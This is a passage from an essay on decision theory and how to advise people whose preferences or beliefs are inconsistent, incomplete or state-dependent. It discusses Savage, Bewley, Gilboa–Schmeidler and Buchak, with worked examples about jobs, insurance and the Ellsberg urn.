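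### Three ways to repair a cycle

If the candidate does decide to become consistent, the money pump gives her no help in deciding how. She can break the cycle by reversing any one of her three preferences:

| Preference she reverses | Her new ranking | Value of promotion to associate professor | Value of promotion to full professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| C over A | A, B, C | $600 | $600 |
| A over B | B, C, A | $600 | $100 |
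| B over C | C, A, B | $100 | $600 |

Each repair keeps two of her original preferences and stops the dean's scheme. But every job comes first in one of the resulting rankings, second in another and last in the third, so consistency gives no reason to recommend any of the jobs over the others.

The last two columns give one set of values, in yearly salary, that would justify each ranking. If each promotion is worth $600 to her, A is worth $6,200, B $6,100 and C $6,000. She could choose between the repairs by thinking about what the promotions are worth to her. But if each is worth only $100, the right ranking is C, B, A, which reverses two of her preferences. An adviser who looked only for the smallest change would never find that ranking.

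The cycle would also break if she stopped ranking some of the jobs, as Bernheim and Rangel would if her choices conflicted. She wouldn't have to claim to know what the promotions are worth.

### How much a helper needs to know

A commenter in the 2009 thread *Post your utility function* claimed that helping someone requires less than a utility function, and that perhaps only completeness and transitivity are needed. Even completeness seems too strong a requirement when the person will make the choice himself. A friend who offers the man with the egg a second, identical egg has helped him, whether or not he can rank eggs against albums. The condition that matters is that a new option must not change his ranking of the old ones. The shopper who bought strawberry jam when there was one other flavour, but nothing when there were thirty, would fail this condition.

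The claim also holds for some risky choices. If one job would be better for Andy whether or not his department closes, his adviser can recommend it knowing only how he ranks the outcomes.

A ranking of outcomes is not enough when the better choice depends on what happens. Suppose a colleague ranks the outcomes exactly as Andy does, with the safe job above losing the old one and below keeping it. On the same scale, Andy gives the safe job 80 and she gives it 40. After the freeze, staying scores about 66 for both of them, so Andy should swap and she should stay. An adviser who knew only their rankings would have no basis for advising them differently, even though both rankings are complete and transitive.

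## Telling the prior apart from the utility function

In Savage's construction, we infer Andy's probabilities from his bets by assuming that $100 is worth as much to him if he loses his job as if he keeps it. Without that assumption, we can infer from his choices only the product of how likely he thinks each state is and how much a prize would matter to him in that state.

### Two explanations of one insurance policy

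Suppose a woman may need an operation next year. She would be equally happy with a ticket that pays $100 if she has the operation and one that pays $100 if she doesn't. This may be because she thinks the operation has a 50% chance and money will matter equally to her either way. Or she may think the chance is only 20% but expect each dollar to matter four times as much if she has the operation, because she would have to pay for help at home.

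The table ignores the falling value of extra dollars.

| | She thinks the operation is likely | She would need the money more |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of no operation | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Probability of an operation | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Utility of $*x* without an operation | *x* | 0.625*x* |
| Utility of $*x* with an operation | *x* | 2.5*x* |

Since 0.8 × 0.625 and 0.2 × 2.5 both equal 0.5, the two explanations give every gamble on the operation the same expected utility. For example, a policy that costs $300 and pays $1,000 if she has the operation leaves her either $300 down or $700 up. Its value is

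0.5 × (−300) + 0.5 × 700 = 200

if she thinks the operation is likely, and

0.8 × 0.625 × (−300) + 0.2 × 2.5 × 700 = 200

if she would need the money more. She buys the policy in both cases.

Then her adviser learns from hospital records that 20% of patients like her have the operation. If money matters equally to her whether or not she has the operation, she has overestimated the risk. The policy is worth 0.8 × (−300) + 0.2 × 700 = −100, and he should talk her out of it. If she already believed the risk was 20%, the policy is still worth 200.

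The value of money often depends on a person's health. Illness brings bills, which make money more useful, but it can also stop someone travelling or eating out, which makes money less useful.

Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives a general recipe for such pairs. Take any explanation with probabilities *p* and a utility function *u* that is the same in every state. Replace *p* with any other probabilities *q*, as long as no state has a probability of zero, and let the utility of a prize *x* in state *s* be

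u_s(*x*) = (p(*s*) / q(*s*)) × u(*x*)

Multiplying by q(*s*) gives p(*s*) × u(*x*) again, so no choice changes.

### What makes Savage's probabilities unique

Savage's theorem gives a single set of probabilities only if each prize has the same utility in every state, which his axioms don't establish. They require the woman to rank prizes in the same order whether or not she has the operation, and, when choosing which of two events to bet on, to choose the same one whatever the prize. She meets both conditions even if she would need the money more in one state than in the other, because she always prefers $200 to $100. The axioms restrict the order of her preferences within each state, but not how much a dollar matters in one state compared with another.

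In 1990 Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane used currencies to illustrate how two observers can apply Savage's theorem correctly to the same preferences and infer different probabilities. Suppose a dollar will buy one euro if interest rates rise and half a euro if they don't. A man is indifferent between a ticket that pays $100 if rates rise and one that pays $100 if they don't. An observer who assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the man either way infers that he thinks a rise has a probability of one half. Another observer assumes that a euro is worth the same to the man either way. In euros, the first ticket pays €100 and the second pays €50, so this observer infers that he thinks a rise has a probability of one third.

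The economist Edi Karni, whom Baccelli quotes, concludes that the uniqueness of the probabilities depends on a convention that the axioms do not imply. Karni and Schmeidler, in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, accept that many sets of probabilities fit the same preferences, but offer a reason from economic theory for selecting one. Wakker and Zank (1999), in *State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space*, drop Savage's requirement that the prize should not affect which event a person prefers to bet on, and show that the remaining axioms give a version of expected utility in which utility depends explicitly on the state.

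There is still a fact about what the woman believes, since she either expects the operation or she doesn't. Elliott argues in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* that explanations can imply the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent.

An adviser can ask her to imagine that a fair coin will decide whether she has the operation, and then ask whether she would rather get $100 if she has it or if she doesn't. If money matters equally to her either way, she will have no preference. If she would need it more after an operation, she will want it then. Her answer separates the two explanations, but she can never make this choice in real life. *State-dependent utility and decision theory*, a survey by Drèze and Rustichini, suggests using hypothetical preferences like these when people cannot influence events. Baccelli argued in an earlier paper that any complete solution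 needs preferences that go beyond choices.

Baccelli's 2019 paper identifies some exceptions. If a person's probabilities vary with the act she is considering, a single set of adjusted utilities has to fit all of them, and sometimes none does. This can happen when she can influence events, and also under several theories that depart from expected utility. Even then, the result assumes that the value of a prize in a given state does not vary with the act. If a person maximises expected utility and has no influence over events, an adviser can never learn her prior from her choices. This is awkward for the proposed format, because such people are the ones it describes perfectly.

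### Trading probability against utility

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a version of decision theory that does not separate prizes from states. It assigns utility to propositions, which can be true or false, such as "I have $100 and need an operation". Savage's convention does not apply here, because having $100 and needing an operation is a different proposition from having $100 and not needing one.

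Bolker, in *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*, explains the mathematics he supplied for this theory. The desirability of a proposition is

des(*A*) = value(*A*) / prob(*A*)

where value(*A*) is the sum of probability times utility over all the ways *A* could be true. Desirability is therefore an average. If *A* is better than *B* and they cannot both be true, "*A* or *B*" must rank between them. Bolker proved that a ranking with this property comes from some probabilities and values if it also meets certain further conditions, but they may not be the only ones.

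*Probability is real and value is complex*, a LessWrong post by Abram Demski, illustrates this with a traveller who must go left or right. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city and the right path to bandits. In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village and the left path to a swamp. The traveller also assigns probabilities to their own choice, and each of the four combinations of world and path has probability 0.25.

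The table gives one possible trade. Each new probability is the old one multiplied by (1 − 0.4 × the old utility), and each new utility is chosen so that probability times utility stays the same.

| World and path | Old probability | Old utility | New probability | New utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left World, left path | 0.25 | 1 | 0.15 | 1.67 |
| Left World, right path | 0.25 | −1 | 0.35 | −0.71 |
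| Right World, left path | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.30 | −0.42 |
| Right World, right path | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.63 |

Going left has a desirability of 0.25 and going right −0.25 with the old numbers, compared with about 0.28 and −0.23 with the new ones. The traveller goes left in both cases, and every other comparison between propositions also stays the same.

Under the new probabilities, the traveller's choice of path is correlated with which world it is, although the choice has no effect on the world. Given that the traveller goes left, the probability of being in Right World is now 0.30 / 0.45, or two-thirds. A reader of the post asked how such a correlation could arise. Demski agreed that it was weird, but replied that it follows from the axioms of Jeffrey and Bolker.

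These trades only work if no probability becomes negative. The factor of 0.4 would give a negative probability to anything with an old utility above 2.5. If utilities have no upper or lower limit, every possible factor makes some probability negative, so no such trade is possible and the probabilities are unique. More data can also make the probabilities unique. The thesis *The Representation of Beliefs and Desires Within Decision Theory* proves this for a person who also ranks conditional statements, such as "if I go left, I will reach the city", in a suitably rational way.

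Another reader objected that nobody has to begin with preferences. One can first set conditions that beliefs must meet, as the physicist E. T. Jaynes did, and bring in utility later. An adviser who asks a client how likely something is has already taken this approach.

### False beliefs and enjoyable bets

So far, the two unknowns have been what a person believes and what she wants. Advice also depends on whether her beliefs are mistaken. *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007), by the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, describes a woman who has just seen a fair coin land heads three times. She can take a bet that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails, or one that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails. She takes the first, although it pays $102.50 on average and the second pays $105. After three tails, she accepts a lower average payoff to have the larger prize on heads.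 Before she has seen any flips, she takes whichever bet pays more on average.

She may believe that a side which hasn't come up for a while is "due", which is the gambler's fallacy. If each dollar matters equally to her, her choice after three heads then implies that she gives tails a probability above 0.54. Or she may know that the coin is fair and enjoy betting on a change, in which case the enjoyment is worth at least $2.50 to her. A friend should correct the false belief but leave the enjoyment alone.

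The simplest extra evidence is what she says. If she puts the chance of tails at 60%, she probably believes in the fallacy. If she says 50%, enjoyment becomes a more likely explanation, though she may be repeating what she learned at school while betting on a hunch. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, focus on choices but think economists should also use stated beliefs.

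Bets for other prizes give further evidence. Suppose that after three heads, she would rather have four apples on heads and four oranges on tails than five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. After three tails, she makes the opposite trade, giving up a piece of fruit to have the oranges on heads. Before any flips, she prefers the bets with five pieces. These choices make sense if she likes oranges more than apples and thinks the side that hasn't come up is due. A taste for gambling with money would not explain them. Recognising her mistake about the coin therefore lets us infer that she prefers oranges, even though the mistake leads her to give up a piece of fruit.

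A theorist could still explain her choices by saying she enjoys having her favourite prize depend on a change, whatever the prize is. Kőszegi and Rabin accept that some rational account can always reproduce the same behaviour. They prefer the gambler's fallacy as an explanation because it predicts her choices in new situations, while a rational account needs another odd taste for each new pattern.

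Real cases are harder to settle. Odean and Barber found that small investors trade so often that the costs substantially reduce their returns. They may overestimate the stocks they buy, or they may enjoy trading. Kőszegi and Rabin suggest offering them bets on whether those stocks will do better than others. But they warn that bets can be misleading about a person's beliefs when she already has a stake in the event. An investor who would be poorer after a crash may bet on one because she would need the money then, not because she expects a crash.

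Similarly, the adviser to the woman facing an operation could offer her a prize unrelated to her health, such as a contribution to her niece's college fund. If she thinks she has an even chance of having the operation, $100 for the niece if she has it is as good as $100 if she doesn't. If she puts the chance at 20%, $100 if she has it is only as good as $25 if she doesn't. The adviser has to assume that she cares equally about the fund whether or not she has the operation. That is more plausible than assuming it about her own spending money, but these bets do not establish it.

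Even when a belief is clearly false, the right advice can be unclear. Kőszegi and Rabin imagine a pregnant woman who wrongly predicts that she will give birth without anaesthetics, then asks for them during labour. If she underestimated the pain, her later choice is the better guide. If she judged the pain correctly but lacked the self-control to carry out her plan, her earlier choice is the better guide.

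### Whose probabilities should the adviser use?

Kőszegi and Rabin use a person's own probabilities to work out what she wants, and the true probabilities to work out what would be good for her. Suppose the woman who has seen three heads can stay with that coin and its two bets, or switch to a new coin with bets that pay $120 on heads and $89 on tails, or $84 on heads and $120 on tails. The new bets are slightly worse, but she won't think that either side of the new coin is due, so she will choose the better bet and average $104.50, compared with $102.50 if she stays. She might still prefer to stay, because she thinks she can predict the old coin. *Behavioral Incentive Compatibility and Empirically Informed Welfare Analysis* (Rees-Jones, 2024) describes the growing use of this approach, in which researchers model people's welfare separately from the mistaken beliefs that lead them to choose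 badly.

Unlike the odds of a fair coin, the odds that Andy's department will close are not known. *Probabilities are not the right concept*, a forum post, makes a similar point about tomorrow's weather, saying that a 10% chance of rain does not refer to any tangible fact about the world. After the hiring freeze, Andy puts the chance of closure at 0.43 and, by that figure, should swap jobs. An adviser who put the chance at 0.05 before the freeze now puts it at only 0.14, and by that figure Andy should stay.

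More evidence may make it unnecessary to choose between the two priors. A second, independent sign of closure, as strong as the freeze, would raise Andy's probability to about 0.69 and his adviser's to about 0.32. Both are above 0.25, the point at which the advice changes, so both priors would lead to the same advice.

Otherwise, they need to find out why they differ. If the adviser knows how often similar companies close departments after a freeze, he should tell Andy. If Andy knows his managers well, the adviser should listen to him. Someone whose dream has made him almost certain that his department will close is easier to correct. He was just as likely to have the dream if the department was safe, so it should not have changed his probability.

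If the adviser and client still differ after sharing everything they know, the adviser has little reason to insist on his own prior. The best default is therefore the client's prior, corrected by evidence. Where good statistics exist, as they do for most operations, they will usually outweigh the client's initial prior.

Updating a prior on evidence can also be easier than replacing it. Suppose the woman facing the operation takes a medical test, and its result is three times as likely if she won't need the operation. The result triples the odds that she won't need it. Under both explanations, the products of probability and utility for the two outcomes were equal before the test, and the product for no operation is now three times the other. The explanations still imply the same choices, so her adviser can use the result without knowing which is right. He would need to know that to replace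 her probability with the hospital's 20%. Using the result this way also requires that the test be taken as equally reliable under both explanations.

### Priors as degrees of caring

Wei Dai, in the LessWrong post *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, asked what a prior could mean before a person has any evidence. He considered probabilities over possible worlds, meaning complete histories of how everything might go, and gave four readings:

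- Only one world is real, and the probabilities are beliefs about which one it is.
- All the worlds are real, and the probabilities are beliefs about which one I am in.
- Some worlds are more real than others, and the probabilities measure how real each one is.
- All the worlds are real, and the probabilities measure how much I care about each one.

To Dai, the numbers seem arbitrary under all four readings. A prior that comes before all evidence should express complete ignorance, but any particular choice of numbers already contains some information. He considered favouring worlds that a short computer program could generate, but that requires an arbitrary choice of programming language. Saying that evolution gave us a sensible prior doesn't help, because evolution would have needed a starting point too. He leaned towards the last reading because it is acceptable for values to be arbitrary,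 while arbitrariness in beliefs seems like a defect.

One reader replied that this would make the difference between a creationist and an atheist a matter of taste. The reader asked why, if no prior is more correct than another, we shouldn't adopt a "wishful thinking" prior, on which everything turns out well. Dai answered that people do not care only about the worlds where things go their way. He asked whether someone convinced that all possible worlds were real would put all their money into lottery tickets. We would still use reasoning to work out what follows from the initial weights, but we would have to use moral philosophy to choose them, as we already do for the utility function.

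On this reading, both factors in the expected-utility formula represent what a person wants. The prior measures how much each world matters to her, and the utility function measures how good things are within it. Splitting their product into a prior and a utility function therefore no longer separates her wants from her beliefs about the facts.

Dai's reading would change little in Andy's case. Andy's 0.2 is not a prior in Dai's sense, because it already reflects years of watching how companies behave. Evidence would still rule out worlds, so a hiring freeze would move his probability exactly as before, and he could still be wrong about what the evidence implies. But if he and his adviser had shared all their evidence, reasoned correctly and still disagreed, the adviser could not tell Andy that he was wrong about the facts, only that the two of them cared about different possibilities.

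## Several utilities, several priors and other attitudes to risk

Before the hiring freeze, Andy put the chance that his department would close at 0.2, and his adviser put it at 0.05. To use the expected-utility formula, they have to agree on one figure. They could instead keep both figures and act only on conclusions that hold for both. An adviser can do the same with several utility functions when a client can't say how much one thing matters to her compared with another.

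### Two careers and a $500 raise

Suppose a woman is choosing between a job near her ageing parents and a better one abroad. She gives the job near her parents 90 points for family and 40 for work, and the job abroad 30 for family and 80 for work. She can't say exactly how much weight family should have, but she is sure it is between 0.3 and 0.6, with work getting the rest.

| Option | Score if family has a weight of 0.3 | Score if family has a weight of 0.6 |
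|---|---|---|
| Job near her parents | 55 | 70 |
| The same job with $500 more | 56 | 71 |
| Job abroad | 65 | 50 |

The job near her parents is better if the weight on family is above 0.4, and the job abroad is better if it is below. If the two jobs were equally good, an extra $500 would make either one better than the other. Here, an extra $500 adds one point to the job near her parents, but the job abroad is still nine points ahead at the lowest weight she accepts. At that rate, the local employer would have to add more than $5,000, or the foreign employer more than $10,000, for its job to be better at every weight she accepts.

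Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory for people like her. (Aumann (1964) corrected one theorem that was false as stated.) Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, explains that Aumann gave conditions under which a single utility function gives *x* a higher number than *y* whenever the person prefers *x* to *y*. But *x* can also get the higher number when the person does not prefer it. With a weight of 0.45 on family, for example, the job near her parents scores 62.5 and the job abroad 57.5, although she prefers neither.

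Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, use a whole set of utility functions, U, so that the gaps in her ranking show up as well. For gambles *p* and *q* with known chances,

*p* is at least as good as *q* if and only if Σ_x *p*(*x*)u(*x*) ≥ Σ_x *q*(*x*)u(*x*) for every u in U

This keeps the other standard axioms, including transitivity and independence, and still makes advice possible. For example, a third job, with 30 points for family and 70 for work, is worse than the job abroad at every weight, so taking it would be a mistake, but taking either of the first two would not be.

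The rule can be too lenient. Suppose a job two hours from her parents scores 60 for family and 55 for work. Neither of the original jobs beats it at every weight, so the rule doesn't exclude it. But at each weight, at least one of them beats it. An adviser could use a stricter rule that keeps only the options that are best for at least one admissible utility function.

### Gaps in values and gaps in knowledge

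The $500 test shows that the woman does not regard the two jobs as equally good, but not why she can't rank them. There may be a right weight for her that she hasn't yet found, or her values may be too vague to determine one, as Infante and colleagues argued about cake and fruit.

We can't tell from her choices which is true. Bewley points out that if she takes the job near her parents, she either will or won't accept a small bribe to switch. An observer who treats every choice as a preference will therefore always find a ranking. Bewley instead lets preferences explain only some choices. The others can be erratic without being irrational, because the person isn't pursuing a settled goal when she makes them.

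The right advice depends on whether her values fix a weight. If they do, she can spend a month in each place to find out what it is, and meanwhile she can average over the possibilities. Treating all weights between 0.3 and 0.6 as equally likely gives the scores of 62.5 and 57.5, so she should take the job near her parents. If her values do not fix a weight, she has no unknown weight to average over, and 0.45 represents her values no better than 0.35 does.

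The best evidence is whether more experience narrows the range. If she has lived in both places and $500 still wouldn't sway her, it is reasonable to conclude that the gap is in her values. It is also possible that she knows what she wants and the adviser has asked too few questions.

### Keeping the current plan

Bewley applies the same test of unanimity to probabilities. He follows the economist Frank Knight in distinguishing risk, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they don't. In Bewley's theory, a person can rank any two gambles with known chances, but has a set of probabilities for everything else. The person prefers one act to another only if its expected utility is higher under every probability in the set. Bewley also assumes inertia, meaning that the person keeps to the existing plan unless an alternative is better in this sense.

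Suppose Andy now accepts every prior probability of closure between 0.05 and 0.2. After the freeze, his probabilities run from about 0.14 to 0.43. An insurer offers him a policy that costs $30 and pays $100 if the department closes. If each dollar matters equally to him, the policy's expected value to him, after its price, ranges from a loss of $16 to a gain of $13, so he stays uninsured. If he already had the policy, he would keep it. He would buy this cover only for less than about $14 and sell it only for more than about $43.

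Bewley thinks ranges like this may explain why people often disagree about the future but seldom bet on it. Two people will bet against each other only if the lowest probability one of them accepts is above the highest that the other accepts. Experiments by Einhorn and Hogarth, which Bewley cites, tended to confirm that people offer less for insurance against an event of vague probability than they ask for providing it.

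Like Wentworth's rule of exchanging only for something strictly better, inertia protects Andy from money pumps, but it is hard to justify as advice. Because the advice changes at 0.25, staying and swapping are unranked for Andy after the freeze, so he stays in job A. A colleague with the same utilities and priors who held the safe job would keep it. Bewley accepts that rationality permits inertia but doesn't require it. An adviser who recommends inertia to Andy approves of his reluctance to swap without checking whether it serves him.

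### Ellsberg's urn

*Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1989) also allows a set of probabilities, but its rule can always rank the options. The rule fits a pattern of choices that Daniel Ellsberg made famous in 1961.

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone will draw one ball, and each of these bets pays $100 if it wins:

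| Bet | Chance of winning | Expected payout in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | $33 |
| Black | 0 to 2/3 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | $33 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | $67 |

People typically choose to bet on red over black, but on black or yellow over red or yellow. No single prior fits both choices. The first implies that red is more likely than black, and the second implies the opposite, because yellow wins under either bet. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, consider such situations ubiquitous outside the laboratory.

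The last column of the table explains the choices. Gilboa and Schmeidler give an act *f* the value

J(*f*) = min_{P ∈ C} Σ_s P(*s*) u(*f*(*s*))

where C is the person's set of probabilities. In words, the person works out the act's expected utility under each probability in the set and takes the lowest.

Gilboa and Schmeidler keep completeness and transitivity but weaken independence, so that it applies only when the thing mixed into both gambles has the same value whatever the state of the world. They also assume that people like to hedge. A bet on black is worth nothing in the worst case, and so is a bet on yellow. But tossing a fair coin to choose between the two bets gives exactly a one-in-three chance of winning, however many balls are black, so the combination is worth $33.

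Andy would now get different advice about the insurance. Suppose the closure would cost him $100. Without the policy, his expected loss in the worst case is $43, and with it he loses $30 for certain, so he should buy it. His beliefs are the same as under Bewley's rule, which told him not to. (Bewley's rule offers no advice at all on Ellsberg's bets, because neither option in either pair is better for every possible number of black balls.)

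The worst-case rule gives the most pessimistic prior a lot of influence. In the choice between jobs, staying is worth only about 66 in the worst case, compared with 80 for swapping. Under this rule, Andy should therefore swap, even if the evidence for a low probability of closure is much better than the evidence for a high one. If he added to the set the near-certainty of closure that he once had in a dream, that prior would determine his choice. So somebody has to judge which priors belong in the set, which may be no easier than choosing a single prior.

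### When evidence arrives

Sets of priors cause more trouble when people learn something. Suppose a woman can choose between "black or yellow" and "red or yellow" and plans to take the first. Before she commits, she hears that the ball is not yellow.

She updates each prior in the ordinary way. If *b* of the balls are black, the probability of red is now 30/(30 + *b*), which could be anything from one-third to 1, and the probability of black could be anything from 0 to two-thirds. At worst, a bet on red is worth $33 and a bet on black is worth nothing, so she abandons her plan and bets on red. If she had heard that the ball was yellow, both bets would have won.

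She will end up with the equivalent of "red or yellow", which she valued at $33 at the start, instead of "black or yellow", which she valued at $67. If she foresees this, she would pay up to about $33 not to hear the news. Under Bewley's rule, she would keep to her plan, since red is better for only some of the possible numbers of black balls.

Evidence can also make a person less certain whatever it turns out to be. Suppose the woman has a ticket that pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads. It is worth $50 under every prior. A friend tosses the coin out of her sight, takes the red balls out of the urn and draws one of the rest. He then tells her only whether the two results match, counting heads with black and tails with yellow as a match. If *q* is the proportion of the remaining balls that are black, then

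P(heads | match) = 0.5*q* / (0.5*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*)) = *q*

and if they don't match, the probability of heads is 1 − *q*. Since *q* could be anything from 0 to 1, so could her probability of heads after either answer. The ticket was worth $50 and is now worth nothing in the worst case. She would have refused $40 for it before her friend spoke, and would accept $10 afterwards, whatever he told her.

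She can avoid both problems by deciding on a policy in advance and keeping to it. But she then has to follow a plan that looks worse by her own rule when she carries it out.

### Buchak's risk function

The philosopher Lara Buchak keeps one utility function and one prior but adds a third ingredient, the person's attitude to risk. Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, starts from what a person is certain to get and adds each possible improvement in turn. If the outcomes, from worst to best, are x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, and Pᵢ is the probability of getting xᵢ or something better, then

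REU = u(x₁) + r(P₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(Pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

REU stands for risk-weighted expected utility. The function r never falls as the probability rises, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility.

Suppose r(p) = p², and someone has an even chance of getting 100 units of utility or nothing. The gamble is worth 0.5² × 100 = 25 to her, half its expected utility. This is also what she would get on average if she played the gamble twice and always received the worse result, which is 100 only a quarter of the time. The utilities already account for how much she would enjoy the prize, so the lower value reflects the extra weight she gives to how badly things could go.

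In Buchak's example, a man can take a stable job with a utility of 4 or join a start-up. The start-up has a 20% chance of failing (utility 1), a 50% chance of moderate success (4), a 29% chance of great success (6) and a 1% chance of amazing success (7).

| Attitude to risk | Start-up | Stable job |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, r(p) = p | 4.01 | 4 |
| Cautious, r(p) = p² | 3.10 | 4 |
| Adventurous, r(p) = √p | 4.88 | 4 |

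Three people who agree about the odds and about how good each outcome would be can therefore get different advice.

The risk function also permits the Allais choices. Take Savage's gambles, and let winning nothing, $500,000 and $2.5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2. With r(p) = p²,

A = 1, and B = 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901

C = 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121, and D = 0.10² × 2 = 0.02

so A beats B and D beats C. The same pattern appears whenever the utility of the larger prize is between 1.21 and 2.99 times that of the smaller one.

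Even so, an adviser shouldn't give a risk function to everyone who chooses this way. *Replies to Commentators* (Buchak 2017) discusses a study by Adam Oliver in which 14 of 38 people made the equivalent choices about health. Only seven gave reasons for both choices. Two were concerned about the worse outcomes, as in Buchak's theory. Two gave reasons that suggested their sense of what counted as a loss had shifted, which Buchak considers irrational, and three gave a mixture of the two kinds of reason. Changing A to B, or D to C, might correct a mistake for some of these people and override a considered attitude for others.

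### What counts as an outcome

Risk-weighted utility makes decisions harder to simplify. Suppose heads gives someone a certain 25, and tails gives her the gamble above, which is also worth 25. Ordinary expected utility would let her replace the gamble with its value and conclude that the whole thing is worth 25. But she has a 25% chance of nothing, a 50% chance of 25 and a 25% chance of 100, so the correct value is

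0.75² × 25 + 0.25² × 75 = 18.75

Most real outcomes are like the gamble, because nobody knows exactly how life will go after accepting a job or winning a prize. In *No escape from Allais*, Thoma and Weisberg (2019) argue that this uncertainty undermines Buchak's account of the Allais choices. They had shown in 2017 that her theory may no longer permit those choices if each sum of money stands for a range of possible lives. With a utility function like the one above and a spread of 0.2 or more around each value, no risk function of the form p^x permits them. At a spread of 0.1 some do, but only for a person who is almost certain that the money would improve his life.

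Buchak answered, first, that large sums mainly make the worst lives less likely, so the ranges should be lopsided, and second, that people who answer Allais's questions treat the prizes as fixed. Thoma and Weisberg find technical and philosophical problems with both answers. The second answer defends people's reasoning in a thought experiment, but it would not help an adviser, whose client has to live with whatever the money brings.

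Richard Pettigrew raised a different difficulty, which Buchak discusses in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* (2015). Suppose one bet pays 100 if a coin lands heads, another pays 100 if it lands tails, and each pays nothing otherwise. Valuing both bets at 50 gives a total squared error of 5,000 however the coin lands, while valuing both at 25 gives 6,250. Buchak accepts that the values her theory assigns are poor estimates in this sense, but says that people need a ranking of acts, not a forecast of what each will pay.

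### Turning down a free dollar

The most serious objection concerns choices made over time. Briggs (2015) argues in *Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle* that people who follow Buchak's theory can end up with a plan that is worse in every state of the world than another plan available to them.

Suppose Rhoda has r(p) = p² and the utilities above, and can choose between A and B. Someone offers to tell her first whether the winning ticket is one of the first eleven, and to pay her a dollar for listening. If it isn't, A and B pay the same. If it is, B is then a ten-in-eleven chance of $2.5 million, worth (10/11)² × 2 ≈ 1.65 to her, and A is worth 1, so she would choose B. If she listens, then, she will end up with B and a dollar. She prefers A without the dollar, so she turns the offer down, even though she could have had A and a dollar by listening and then choosing A regardless.

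Buchak agrees that it would be irrational to listen without thinking ahead and then take B. But she sees two defences for a Rhoda who does think ahead. If Rhoda can decide now what she will do later, she should listen, take the dollar and stick to A. If she can't, A with a dollar was never an option for her. Her position is then unfortunate but not irrational, like that of two people who each act sensibly but get a result that both like less than another they could have reached together.

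The first defence is more useful to someone who wants advice, because it comes with a plan that secures the dollar. To follow that plan, after the announcement she has to turn down an option she values at 1.65 for one she values at 1.

Buchak's reply to a similar problem about bets also depends on looking ahead. Jacob has the same risk function and values every dollar equally. One bookmaker will sell him, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if an event with a probability of 0.3 occurs. A second will buy an identical ticket from him for 50 cents. If Jacob considers the offers separately, he refuses both, because the first ticket is worth only 9 cents to him and he would want at least 51 cents to sell one. He then misses a certain profit of 40 cents. Buchak says he should consider the offers together and accept both, but that if he didn't know the second was coming, he was unlucky rather than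 irrational.

So the right price for a gamble depends on the other gambles a person has and expects. A single even chance of 100 or nothing is worth 25 to a person whose r is p². If she considers 100 independent gambles of this kind as a package, and their utilities add up, they are worth about 47 each, close to the 50 that ordinary expected utility gives. Someone who considers the gambles in her life together in this way has little use for a risk function in everyday purchases and small bets. The risk function matters mainly for rare, large decisions, such as whether to join the start-up.

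### When someone has to decide

An adviser who leaves two options unranked may still help. The woman with two job offers knows which jobs to rule out and how large a raise would settle the question, and nobody has presented an invented weight as hers. Andy knows that he needs evidence about whether the chance of closure is above 0.25. If he had heard only the figure of 0.43, he might not have looked for that evidence.

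A doctor with an unconscious patient still has to decide what to do. Suppose the patient has a 10% chance of surviving without treatment and a 60% chance with drugs. A newer operation gives a 50% to 80% chance, depending on which studies the doctor trusts. Both treatments are better than nothing on every estimate, so she can rule out doing nothing without choosing between the studies.

She still has to choose a treatment. The drugs are better in the worst case, with a 60% chance of survival against 50% for the operation. If she treats every estimate for the operation as equally likely, the operation is better, by 65% to 60%. Under Bewley's inertia, she would keep to whichever treatment she had decided on first. A risk function would not change the comparison between 65% and 60%, because the only outcomes are survival and death, and any function that rises with the probability favours the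 higher chance of survival.

If the patient once said she would rather have a well-tested treatment, her preference gives the doctor a reason to use the drugs. Otherwise the doctor has to pick a rule herself, and she should write down which one she used so that the patient can disagree with it later.

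## People who reason within limits and whose values change

A doctor comparing two treatments can take a few seconds to work out the chance of survival under each. But most decisions involve more options and consequences than anyone can check, and some decisions change the person who makes them. Expected utility may still be the right standard for judging such decisions, but people also need a procedure they can carry out to reach a good choice.

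### Reading every phone plan

Suppose a woman has to choose one of ten phone plans. Each independently has a 50% chance of saving her $48 and otherwise saves her nothing. Reading the small print of one plan takes time worth $4 to her.

| What she does | Average saving | Average cost of reading | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads all ten and takes the best | $48 | $40 | $8 |
| Picks one at random | $24 | $0 | $24 |
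| Reads until she finds a good one | $48 | $8 | $40 |

The best plan by this standard is the one that saves her the most. If she applies the standard directly, by working out what every plan would save, she ends up with less than if she had picked a plan at random.

The cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths include the cost of thinking in their theory of resource rationality. For a given person in given surroundings, the best procedure *h* is the one that maximises

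E[utility of the choice that *h* leads to] − E[cost of carrying out *h*]

This keeps expected utility as the standard but uses it to judge procedures. Finding the best procedure may take even more thought than the original choice, so a person who had to do it alone would be no better off. But someone else can find it once and teach it to many people.

### Teaching people to plan backwards

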